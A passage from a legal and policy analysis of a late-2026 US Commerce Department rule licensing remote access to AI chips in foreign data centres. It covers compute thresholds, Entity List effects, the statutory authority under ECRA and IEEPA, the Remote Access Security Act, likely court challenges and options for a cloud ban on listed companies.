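Known purchases by Chinese organisations range from far below the threshold to far above it. One server with eight H100s, the kind of machine Shenzhen University ordered through Amazon, comes to about 1 percent of the threshold. USTC's 4,000 A100s, at 4,992 TPP each, total about 20 million TPP, so an order of that size would now need a licence if the servers were abroad. Tencent's 15,000 B200 chips in Japan total 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold.

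TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese company that rents 757 H100s for a year stays below it with 6.6 million chip-hours, while one that rents 1,000 for a day exceeds it with only 24,000. A developer that can wait could therefore do a lot of training on a cluster just under the limit.

The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. The comparison is loose, because the older limit applied to chips shipped to a buyer, while the new one applies to computing power that covered companies can use.

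### Whether BIS counts one customer or all of them

Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 500 H100s to Zhipu and 500 to an unrelated Shanghai start-up. Each company uses 7.9 million TPP, and together they use 15.8 million. The provider needs a licence only if BIS adds the two amounts together.

Law firms disagree about whether the threshold applies to each restricted company separately or to all of them combined. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as computing provided to "a" restricted company and advises data centres to track the total for each customer group. WilmerHale refers to the access that "companies" covered by the rule receive, which suggests a combined total. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and AnJie Broad treat the question as open. BIS's explanation of the rule is also inconsistent, referring to computing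 power for "an entity" in one sentence and to "companies" in others.

The better reading is that the threshold counts all customers together. It applies to a data centre that provides more than a certain amount, and most of the law firms refer to customers in the plural. The best argument for counting each customer separately is the rule's purpose. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, and 758 unrelated customers with one H100 each could not train a large model together. BIS can also collect figures by company, since it requires them from providers that use the exception for recommender systems. But a provider that wrongly counted customers separately could lose its supply of chips, so most will probably count them together.

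In that case, whether Zhipu could rent 500 H100s without a licence would depend on the provider's other customers. A provider that already rents 300 to another Chinese company would have only 457 left to offer.

### Linked sites and several providers

BIS also adds up computing across linked data centres, which are separate sites whose network lets them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", according to the definition quoted in Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026). The link can be digital, so the buildings need not be close together. But according to AnJie Broad, sites do not count as linked merely because the same group owns them or their owners do business together.

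This stops a provider from dividing one large cluster between two buildings, but it does less to stop a customer from using several providers. If Zhipu rented 700 H100s from each of three unrelated companies, it would have 2,100 chips and 33 million TPP, but none of the data centres would exceed the threshold unless it also served other Chinese customers. If Zhipu's engineers connected the sites to train one model, BIS could argue that Zhipu had linked them itself. Zhipu could avoid that argument by running a separate job at each site, or by using all three to answer its users' questions.

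### Who counts as a covered customer

The test is where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. But BIS expects data centres to find out whether people or companies in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of their customers. It said companies might otherwise escape the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

Law firms disagree on the wider question. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be expanding the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day goes further and describes the licence requirement as covering customers that people in China own or control. AnJie Broad looks at where a company is headquartered, and says that having Chinese founders, employees or minority shareholders does not by itself decide whether the company is covered. This reading is closer to the requirement's wording. A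 Singapore company founded by former Zhipu engineers is not covered just because of who founded it, though a provider would be wise to find out who runs it.

BIS also counts some computing that a covered company does not access directly, such as the chips a foreign developer uses to train or provide models for a Chinese company. Providing a model could include ordinary commercial sales. A German developer might rent 5,000 H100s, train a model for its own purposes and sell access to hundreds of companies, including Zhipu. It is unclear whether all 5,000 chips would count or only those that process Zhipu's prompts. Counting all of them would make it risky for any large developer outside the United States to have a Chinese customer.

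### What suppliers and data centres have to find out

The licence requirement depends on whether the supplier knows of a prohibited use, but BIS also expects suppliers to investigate. A company selling servers to a foreign data centre must obtain enough information about how the data centre checks its customers, and must be able to give that information to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. AnJie Broad advises that a signed declaration without a verifiable explanation of the suspicious facts is not enough.

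These checks should identify Zhipu if it signs a contract in its own name or through a subsidiary. They are less likely to expose a sublease through an independent reseller with no Chinese owners. The provider and its supplier would need a licence only if they knew of Zhipu's indirect access or had good reason to suspect it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer therefore expects data centres to rewrite their contracts to make customers disclose their own customers.

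BIS can also impose the licence requirement where a supplier has no knowledge. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that BIS may notify companies, individually or by amending the EAR, that particular transactions need a licence because the risk of diversion is unacceptable.

### Chips that are already in place

A data centre may buy its chips to serve European customers and later take on Chinese customers. That change of end use counts as a transfer (in-country), even if the servers stay in the same racks under the same operator. Whoever holds the chips at that point needs a licence, whether or not they imported them.

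If a Malaysian provider rents 500 H100s to Zhipu and has no other Chinese customers, it is below the threshold. If Zhipu asks for another 300, the total processing performance rises to 12.7 million, and the provider needs a licence before it grants access to the extra chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in advance. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) traces that duty to section 744.24(e).

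BIS treats a new remote customer as a new use of the server, which lets it regulate something very close to a service under rules written for goods. WilmerHale doubts that the statute clearly supports every part of this approach.

Providers that were already above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that they must have the licence by then, not merely have applied. BIS describes these providers as supplying a "significant volume" of computing power but does not define the phrase. WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12,000,000 threshold.

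It is less clear what a provider would violate by missing the deadline. A Japanese data centre that has served the same Chinese customer since 2025 changes nothing by serving it for another month, so it is hard to identify a transfer. BIS says only that such providers will "face future export restrictions", which sounds like a threat to withhold new chips. AnJie Broad thinks BIS might go further, treating continued service as an unauthorised change of use and responding with fines, a cut-off of supplies or an Entity List entry. The first interpretation fits BIS's words better, but losing access to new chips would still be a serious penalty for a business that has to keep buying them to compete.

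### Licences and the exception for recommender systems

Section 744.24 allows no licence exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise. BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption for or against. By contrast, according to Katten, direct sales to companies headquartered in restricted countries still face a presumption of denial, apart from the limited pathway for weaker chips going to China or Macau. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of renting 1,000 B200s in Japan than of buying them. BIS has not yet had time to show how it will use this discretion.

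The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products in an online shop or chooses the next video on a social network. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. The system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations. To use the exception, a provider must give BIS the names of the covered companies, the total TPP it provides to them and evidence of the checks that led it to conclude the exception applies.

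The exception does not help Zhipu's language models. It could help large Chinese retailers, but BIS drafted it inconsistently. Katten points out that under the preamble, operators serving recommender systems have 90 days before they need a licence, while the regulation itself excludes such systems from the requirement. The regulation should normally prevail over the preamble, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

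### What being on the Entity List changes

The table shows how section 744.24 applies to listed companies and whether the listing makes a difference. It assumes that all the Malaysian servers were lawfully in place before 19 November 2026, that the new rentals begin after that date, and that Zhipu is the only Chinese customer unless the table mentions another.

| Listed company and rental | Does section 744.24 require a licence? | Does the listing change the result? |
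|---|---|---|
| Zhipu rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia (15.8 million TPP) | Yes | It may affect whether BIS grants the licence |
| Zhipu rents 500 H100s in Malaysia (7.9 million) | No | Probably not |
| Zhipu and an unlisted Shanghai company rent 500 each in the same Malaysian data centre (15.8 million) | Yes, if BIS adds customers together | It may affect whether BIS grants the licence |
| A listed Indian enrichment plant rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia (158 million) | No | Probably not |
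| Zhipu or the Indian plant rents 10,000 H100s in Virginia (158 million) | No | No |

Above the threshold, Zhipu's provider needs a licence for the same reason as any other Chinese company's provider. The presumption of denial in Zhipu's entry applies only to licences that the entry requires, and section 744.11 probably does not require one for a rental. But BIS can still consider the listing in a case-by-case review, and it would be unlikely to approve a large rental to a company that it had listed for advancing China's military modernisation.

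Below the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, the new rule has not changed Zhipu's position much. The Entity List probably does not stop Zhipu from renting chips, though reserving particular machines might make it their end user under section 744.11. AnJie Broad warns that companies under the threshold still need to check the Entity List and the other controls.

The separate licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil could make the listing more important, because it applies no matter how little of the computing Chinese companies will use. BIS can attach conditions to those licences, so it could forbid a Malaysian provider from renting even one new server to a listed company. It already requires buyers of H200-class chips in China to deny listed companies access to those chips.

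That would leave Zhipu several ways to rent 500 H100s. It could use servers that reached Malaysia before the rule, or a data centre in Japan, which is not one of the five countries. It could also rent from an American-owned data centre in Malaysia, because suppliers do not need the destination licence when the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Those suppliers must still send BIS monthly reports on what they shipped and to whom.

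The Indian example shows most clearly that the rule does not simply extend the Entity List to cloud computing. BIS considers the enrichment plant too risky to receive even an ordinary office computer without a licence, but the plant can rent thirteen times as many H100s as would trigger the rule for a Chinese company. Section 744.6 could still stop an American provider from renting chips to the plant if the provider knew they were being used for nuclear explosives. The headquarters test would cover a listed firm in Singapore or Seoul only if its ultimate parent were in Macau or a D:5 country.

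### Renting inside the United States

Zhipu can avoid section 744.24 entirely by renting any number of chips in a US data centre. This seems backwards, since an American company needs a licence under the rule to rent Zhipu 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt but not to rent it 10,000 in Virginia. The rule doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States because BIS designed it to license the movement of chips abroad.

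The exemption does not make every such rental lawful. AnJie Broad advises Chinese companies that American cloud services can still involve a release of controlled software or technology, a military end use, sanctions or the restrictions on US persons. An ordinary commercial training run may involve none of these. Distance hardly matters either, because an engineer in Beijing can start a training run on servers in Virginia as easily as on servers in Malaysia.

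The Entity List does not require Chinese developers or American providers to avoid these rentals, but both may have commercial reasons to do so. An American provider would hold the developer's models and data within reach of American courts, and the provider may not want the publicity. The Remote Access Security Act would cover these rentals, according to AnJie Broad, but only the House has passed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that President Trump has also talked about restricting the data centres that American companies run abroad, but has not made clear what the policy would be.

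### The Entity List as a punishment for providers

BIS did not include the Entity List in the test for customers, but in its summary of the rule it mentioned Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions as possible penalties for foreign persons involved in evasion. BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

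The list is much better suited to this purpose than to stopping a company from renting, because a provider has to keep buying hardware. The maximum civil fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and BIS might struggle to collect it from a provider with no assets in the United States. To cut off that provider's supply of new chips, BIS only has to list it and have suppliers cooperate.

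The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that the government wanted to list Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. It did not report that BIS had done so.

### Early reactions

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, the day after BIS announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen that week, with export controls expected on the agenda. The rule still took effect two days later.

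The US government seems to have been divided too. BIS's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an odd thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale took this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all.

In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, predicted that the rule would raise costs for Chinese AI developers and slow innovation. Li thought it was "great news" for Chinese chipmakers, which would have the Chinese market to themselves. Steven Hai, of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, said Beijing wanted a shift to domestic chips in the long run.

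The speed of that shift is less certain. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Pak that Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia's chips and that domestic manufacturers had not kept up with demand, though this could start to change in 2027. These were forecasts from the first days after the announcement. The reported delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is consistent with Li's prediction, but existing providers still have until February to get their licences.

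Malaysia had begun to tighten its oversight before the rule came out. Its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Power use gives a rough check on how many chips a data centre is running but does not show who is renting them.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster has encouraged the industry to comment on the threshold level and on how computing power is added up. BIS has not promised to respond before 17 February, so some data centre operators may have to decide whether they need a licence without knowing whether two Chinese customers count as one.

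## Whether the statute allows the Commerce Department to license rented computing

BIS issued the November rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), even though it had supported a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access. WilmerHale called this a notable feature of the rule.

Whether BIS needed the bill depends on what it is licensing. ECRA gives it a firm basis for blocking shipments of chips to a data centre based on who will use them there. The basis is much weaker when no chip moves and nobody puts one to a new use. BIS could try to write a ban on renting to listed companies either as a limit on those shipments or as a limit on the rental itself.

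### What Congress put in ECRA

ECRA's definitions closely follow those in the EAR. According to the U.S. Code (2020), an item is "a commodity, software, or technology", an export includes "the shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States", and an in-country transfer happens when an item gets a new end use or a new end user inside one foreign country.

None of these definitions mentions services or computing power. In a 2009 opinion, BIS rejected the idea that computing power is a commodity. Somebody could argue that it is one, as electricity is to traders, because Congress did not define "commodity".

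The main grant of power is section 4812 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the President*, which requires the President to control "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items" under US jurisdiction, whether Americans or foreigners carry them out. Under section 4813, the Commerce Secretary must list foreign persons and end uses that threaten the United States, and restrict the supply of controlled items to those persons and for those uses. The Secretary can also set licence conditions that bind foreign companies, and can take "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter".

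ECRA gives BIS much less power over services. It covers the activities of US persons, wherever they are, that relate to:

- nuclear explosive devices
- missiles
- chemical or biological weapons
- whole plants for chemical weapons precursors
- foreign maritime nuclear projects
- foreign military, security or intelligence services.

Congress added the word "security" to the last of these in December 2022. Section 744.6 of the EAR is based on this power. The statutory provision does not mention AI or cloud computing, and ECRA has no equivalent list for foreign persons.

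### The argument that BIS already has the power

The argument for BIS's authority has three steps:

1. BIS may restrict the movement of an item because of its end use.
2. Supplying computing power to a barred customer is an end use of a chip.
3. When somebody starts using a chip abroad in that way, its end use changes, which makes the change an in-country transfer.

BIS's power to restrict items by end use is well established. In 2009, BIS was already limiting remote use of exported computers under License Exception APP. Tan wrote in May 2026 that BIS could restrict foreign data centres' cloud services through conditions on chip exports, but had chosen not to.

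ECRA ties the Secretary's list of threatening end uses to specific purposes, such as stopping weapons proliferation, terrorism and "military programs that could pose a threat" to the United States or its allies. A Chinese company training a shopping assistant is not obviously engaged in any of these activities. But section 4812 also serves the broader aim of preserving American military superiority, and a court would probably be reluctant to overrule BIS on whether large-scale AI training helps China's armed forces.

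ECRA does not define "end use", so it is harder to say whether serving a particular customer counts as one. Suppose a Malaysian workshop uses an American machine tool to make missile parts for a foreign customer. The workshop is providing a service and the tool never leaves the building, but few people would deny that BIS can control that use. Training a model for Zhipu seems to be an end use of a chip in the same way. Congress also told the President to apply controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction", so a provider would struggle to argue that a service contract puts its chips beyond BIS's control.

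BIS defined the restricted use mainly by the customer. A cluster running the same program may need a licence if the customer is based in Beijing but not if the customer is based in Paris. A challenger could argue that this amounts to licensing customers, and that BIS could equally decide whose documents a shop in Kuala Lumpur may print on an American printer. BIS could reply, correctly, that Congress allowed it to restrict items by person as well as by use. But the power over persons concerns items going "to" them, which again raises the question of whether a remote customer receives anything.

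The argument that a new use counts as a transfer is strongest when a provider takes on a new customer. The legal basis for BIS's February deadline is unclear because the argument is weak for a data centre that was already serving Chinese companies.

A challenger might also point to the requirement that the change take place within one foreign country. If a Malaysian provider switches a server from a local customer to Zhipu, the new user is in Beijing, so the challenger could say the change involves two countries. But the requirement more naturally refers to the server's location. Otherwise, a provider could hand control of a server to somebody in another country without exporting, reexporting or transferring it.

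So BIS could probably restrict listed companies from renting computing power in foreign data centres without a new statute. It could make supplying computing power to a listed party a restricted end use, and require a licence to send chips to any data centre that does so. BIS said it listed Zhipu for advancing China's military modernisation, and that reason fits ECRA's stated purposes at least as well as a test based on where a company is headquartered.

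BIS has even clearer power to list the data centre companies themselves, since ECRA expressly lets it restrict items going to listed foreign persons. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November.

### The argument that BIS lacks the power

Opponents can start with the statute's list of US persons' activities, in which Congress named the services BIS may control and limited that control to US persons. Courts often infer from such a list that Congress meant to exclude what it left out. If renting out chips is a service, as BIS has said since 2009, a Malaysian company's rental to Zhipu is not on the list, and the company is not a US person.

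This objection is convincing against a rule that requires a licence for the rental itself, but much weaker against a rule about shipping chips, because Congress separately gave BIS power over where items go and what people use them for. The November rule has elements of both. WilmerHale notes that it appears to regulate foreign companies' provision of computing power, although BIS wrote the licence requirement as a control on hardware.

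Under the list, BIS could require a licence before an American cloud company rents chips to a Chinese police force or intelligence agency, even if the chips are in Virginia. To cover rentals to Zhipu, BIS would have to connect them to one of those services or to a weapon on the list. BIS has read the list broadly before, when it used section 744.6 to restrict Americans from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese chip factories. It might similarly notify American providers that training large models for listed developers could support military intelligence. But the more ordinary commercial work the notice covered, the harder it would be to justify.

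Opponents can also argue that BIS disclaimed this power in a 2009 opinion. Its age weakens that argument, because BIS was interpreting its own regulations nine years before Congress passed ECRA, when those regulations rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). BIS also did not give up its power to put conditions on exported hardware.

A court could still use the opinion against BIS by inferring that Congress accepted the agency's view that cloud computing services are not items. Congress adopted very similar definitions in 2018, when that view had been public for years.

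WilmerHale says BIS had advocated passage of the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the statute. Some of the bill's supporters said so explicitly. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) quotes Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsored the Senate version, saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when somebody trains a model by remote access.

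Other supporters described the problem differently. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reproduces the House debate, in which the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access". Gabe Amo, who led for the Democrats, said only that the law did not "explicitly" cover it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the bill "makes it clear" that export control law covers cloud computing, which could mean that the law already did.

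These statements should not count for much. Legislators' statements from 2026 are poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and an agency may want express power to avoid a lawsuit over implied power. The bill would also let BIS license rentals inside the United States, which the November rule does not attempt. BIS could want that power and still believe it already has the authority to restrict shipments to foreign data centres.

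The opponents' best precedent may be *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). The Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco products, partly because the agency had long denied having that power and Congress had passed several tobacco laws on that understanding. BIS's denials are fewer and narrower, and Congress has not yet passed a law on remote access. If Congress soon passes one that is narrower than BIS's rule, opponents will be able to argue that Congress has set the limits.

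### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service". The person must be in a different place from the item, and the Commerce Secretary must determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

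The bill would add remote access to most of ECRA's references to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, including those in its provisions on licences and penalties. BIS would no longer have to show that an item had moved or that its use had changed. Latham & Watkins explains that BIS treats items under US jurisdiction and items subject to the EAR as the same thing, so the bill would cover servers in both Virginia and Malaysia.

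The table compares BIS's current powers with those it would have under the bill. The last column assumes that BIS makes the serious-risk determination and writes the necessary regulations.

| What happens | Can BIS require a licence under ECRA now? | Could it under the bill? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier sends chips to a Malaysian data centre that will serve Zhipu | Probably, because of the end use | Yes |
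| The data centre takes on Zhipu as a new customer | Probably, as a change of end use | Yes |
| The data centre continues an existing rental to Zhipu | Doubtful | Yes |
| An American company rents Zhipu chips in Virginia | Only if the rental falls within the list of US persons' activities | Yes |

The bill would also let BIS apply Entity List restrictions to cloud use. Section 4813 now allows the Secretary to restrict exports, reexports and in-country transfers to listed foreign persons, and the bill would extend that power to remote access.

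Under the bill, BIS could act against listed companies from any foreign country, because the text refers to "a foreign person" and names no countries. BIS could therefore stop a listed Indian enrichment plant from renting H100s, which the November rule does not do. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, described the definition more narrowly, telling the House that it covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

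Passing the bill would not automatically bar every listed company from renting cloud computing, although Tan thought that listed Chinese companies and their majority-owned subsidiaries would "presumably" face automatic restrictions under new cloud controls. Zhipu's entry takes effect through section 744.11 of the EAR, which the bill would leave unchanged, so BIS would have to amend that section or write a new one. Latham & Watkins likewise says that BIS would need regulations to specify the items, licence requirements and review policies. The restrictions would cover unlisted subsidiaries only if BIS revived the Affiliates Rule or wrote something similar.

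BIS would also have to decide which cloud services to restrict. If it simply added remote access to section 744.11, a company with an entry as broad as Zhipu's might need a licence before an employee could use a website hosted on an American server. The serious-risk test should prevent that, because BIS would struggle to explain how such use was dangerous. But the bill does not say whether the Secretary can make one determination for a whole class of chips, or for everything a listed company might do with them.

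The House text gives no examples of a serious risk. According to Latham & Watkins, the Senate version mentions training AI models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out offensive cyber operations or conduct surveillance that undermines human rights. A 2024 version also covered remote access to quantum computers.

The definition also treats carelessness oddly. It covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", but those words describe the foreign person's access, not the provider's decision to supply it. If a provider failed to notice that a reseller was acting for Zhipu, the provider is the company BIS would most want to hold responsible. The bill would allow penalties for providing access, so BIS could probably address this in its regulations. The bill would not lower the standard for proving intent in criminal cases.

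The Commerce Department would have to keep the relevant congressional committees informed of planned regulations and their likely effect on the US economy, but would not need the committees' approval.

### The bill's progress and the defence bill

The House first passed a version of the bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 51 votes to 0. The full House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate sent its own version to the Banking Committee, where it was still pending when Latham & Watkins wrote in March.

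Lawler then offered the bill's full text as an amendment in June, apparently to the annual defence bill (Lawler, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reported that this version had nothing comparable to the chip restrictions senators were proposing, which suggests that Lawler's amendment was not included.

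In November, a scandal at Nvidia renewed interest in chip controls. Mint's *Jensen Huang controversy triggers fresh US push*, citing the Financial Times, listed the Remote Access Security Act among several bills under consideration and reported that lawmakers might attach some of them to the final defence bill.

By early December they had chosen three others: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach them. The AI OVERWATCH Act now includes provisions, backed by McCormick, to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had added provisions on overseas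 data centres to the act.

Congress may therefore legislate on remote access without passing the Remote Access Security Act. As of 5 December, the final wording was not public and accounts of it differed. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and on remote access to them. Eastland reports that the act aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. An earlier summary from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) described a weaker measure, under which the Commerce Department would certify that certain chip exports would not help unauthorised parties get remote access.

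If the final provisions resemble these descriptions, they will restrict companies by country and will not give BIS a general power to apply the Entity List to cloud use. A listed Indian or South Korean company would be in much the same position as before. The Remote Access Security Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, unless the Senate passes it first.

### How a court might take up the dispute

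Companies usually challenge federal rules under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which sets out how agencies must make rules and when courts can overturn them. But Section 4821 exempts BIS's work under ECRA from most of the APA, including the parts on public comment and judicial review. A company therefore cannot use the APA to argue that BIS ignored important evidence or should have asked for comments before the November rule took effect.

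A company can still argue that BIS acted outside its powers altogether, but that claim is hard to win. In *FedEx v. Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx argued that BIS could not hold it strictly liable for helping customers to break export rules. The federal appeals court in Washington considered the claim despite ECRA's exemption, but rejected it because BIS had not plainly exceeded its authority. A chip supplier challenging the November rule would face the same test. BIS's argument about end use is probably strong enough to defeat such a challenge for new shipments, even if a judge preferred another interpretation.

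After the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), BIS can no longer count on a court deferring to its interpretation of "end-use," which is ambiguous when applied to cloud computing. For 40 years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

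However, the Court based *Loper Bright* on the APA's judicial review provisions, from which ECRA exempts BIS, so the decision may matter less in a direct challenge to the November rule than in a dispute over, say, fishing or pollution rules. The exemption does not entitle BIS to deference, but the company would have to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its authority.

*Loper Bright* could matter more if the government prosecuted somebody for breaking the rule. The defendant could argue that BIS had no power to require a licence, and the judge would have to decide what ECRA covers. Judges may still find an agency's interpretation persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently since soon after the statute passed, but BIS cannot easily claim to have done so with its view of remote access. A data centre that merely continued an existing rental would have the best case, because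 BIS would have to identify what it had transferred.

A lawsuit in June 2026 might have clarified some of this. BIS had ordered the AI developer Anthropic to get permission before exporting two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or making them available to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic shut off access for all customers. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with software developers in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*.

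The case could have tested whether letting a foreigner use software on somebody else's server is an export. BIS had said in its 2014 opinion that it is not. But Legion dropped the suit in July after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Chip suppliers and data centres may be similarly reluctant to sue BIS, because they will need it to approve their future licences.

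### Emergency powers as another basis

IEEPA, the statutory basis for the EAR before ECRA, might let the government restrict cloud rentals more directly. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists it among the laws that the United States uses to restrict exports. The President must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The government can then regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest.

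This power covers services as well as commodities, software and technology. The Treasury uses it to ban services to people on its sanctions list, and the President could use it to stop American companies from renting chips to companies on the Entity List.

IEEPA would be most useful for servers rented out in the United States, where ECRA is weakest. It applies to people and property under US jurisdiction, so the government could use it to stop an American provider from renting Zhipu a server in Virginia. It is less suited to stopping a Malaysian company from renting Zhipu a server in Malaysia, although the government could threaten that company with sanctions. ECRA gives BIS more direct control in that case because the EAR still apply to American chips after export.

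Using IEEPA would also carry more legal risk. IEEPA lacks ECRA's exemption from the APA, so companies could seek ordinary judicial review of the Commerce Department's rules, and *Loper Bright* would apply in full. IEEPA also protects personal communications and the exchange of informational materials. In 2020, federal courts relied on those protections to block the Commerce Department from banning hosting and other services for TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A computing provider could claim the same protections, though renting out processors to train a model looks much less like exchanging information than running a video app does.

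In January 2024, BIS proposed using IEEPA to regulate cloud computing. American cloud providers would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have to tell BIS when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposal would also let the Commerce Department restrict or prohibit accounts for particular foreign persons or places connected with malicious cyber activity.

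The proposal would have required identity checks on customers who bought American cloud services through a reseller, as Shenzhen University did. It would not have barred listed companies from renting chips, and its main value for enforcing the Entity List would have been the information from those checks.

BIS does not appear to have finalized the proposal. It based the customer checks on a January 2021 executive order about malicious foreign use of American cloud services, and the AI reports on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In May 2026, Tan still described BIS as having limited tools for restricting remote access to data centres inside the United States. The 2021 order might support revised customer checks, but it concerns cyberattacks, so a general ban on renting chips to listed companies would probably need a new order.

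## The case for and against a cloud ban tied to the Entity List

The most direct way to stop listed companies from renting chips would be to require any provider to get a licence before giving a listed party remote use of controlled chips. BIS would probably need a new power from Congress to apply this requirement in American data centres. If it got that power and imposed the requirement, it would presumably refuse most licences for a company like Zhipu, so the requirement would work as a ban.

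Such a ban would be a useful addition to the November rule but a poor replacement for it. A provider that had to turn Zhipu away could rent the same chips to any Chinese company that BIS had not listed.

### Four ways to restrict rentals

The table compares this ban with three alternatives: a ban on all cloud services to listed parties, the control based on headquarters and volume that BIS adopted in November, and a requirement to identify customers with no limit on serving them.

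| Option | Whose rentals it restricts | Whom it misses | What a provider must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on renting controlled chips to listed parties | Listed companies of any nationality, even for one server | Unlisted companies, including most subsidiaries of listed ones while the Affiliates Rule is suspended | Customers' names and addresses, and whether they are acting for a listed party |
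| Ban on all cloud services to listed parties | The same companies, for email and storage as well as chips | The same companies | The same facts, for every user of every online service |
| Headquarters and volume | Covered companies, listed or not, above 12,000,000 TPP | Small rentals, rentals in the United States, and listed companies from most other countries | Customers' headquarters, owners and total computing |
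| Customer identification alone | Nobody's | Everybody | Who each customer is, including customers of resellers |

Both the November rule and a cloud ban tied to the Entity List would apply if Zhipu rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia. Only the ban would apply if Zhipu rented 500 there or any number in Virginia, or if the listed Indian enrichment plant rented 10,000. The ban would not cover an unlisted Shanghai start-up, which the November rule covers.

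That last difference matters most for the total computing available to Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented clusters provide about a third of the computing that China can use for the most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. In its model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented computing that the November rule stops would set China's frontier computing back by a little over a month by the end of 2028. A ban on listed companies alone would cause little of that delay if the chips Zhipu gave up went to its Chinese competitors.

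The November rule's exception for recommender systems is a weakness that a ban on named companies would not share. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. DayOne runs the two largest data centres that ChinaTalk tracks in the Malaysian state of Johor. If BIS reads the exception broadly, a large share of Chinese rentals could continue.

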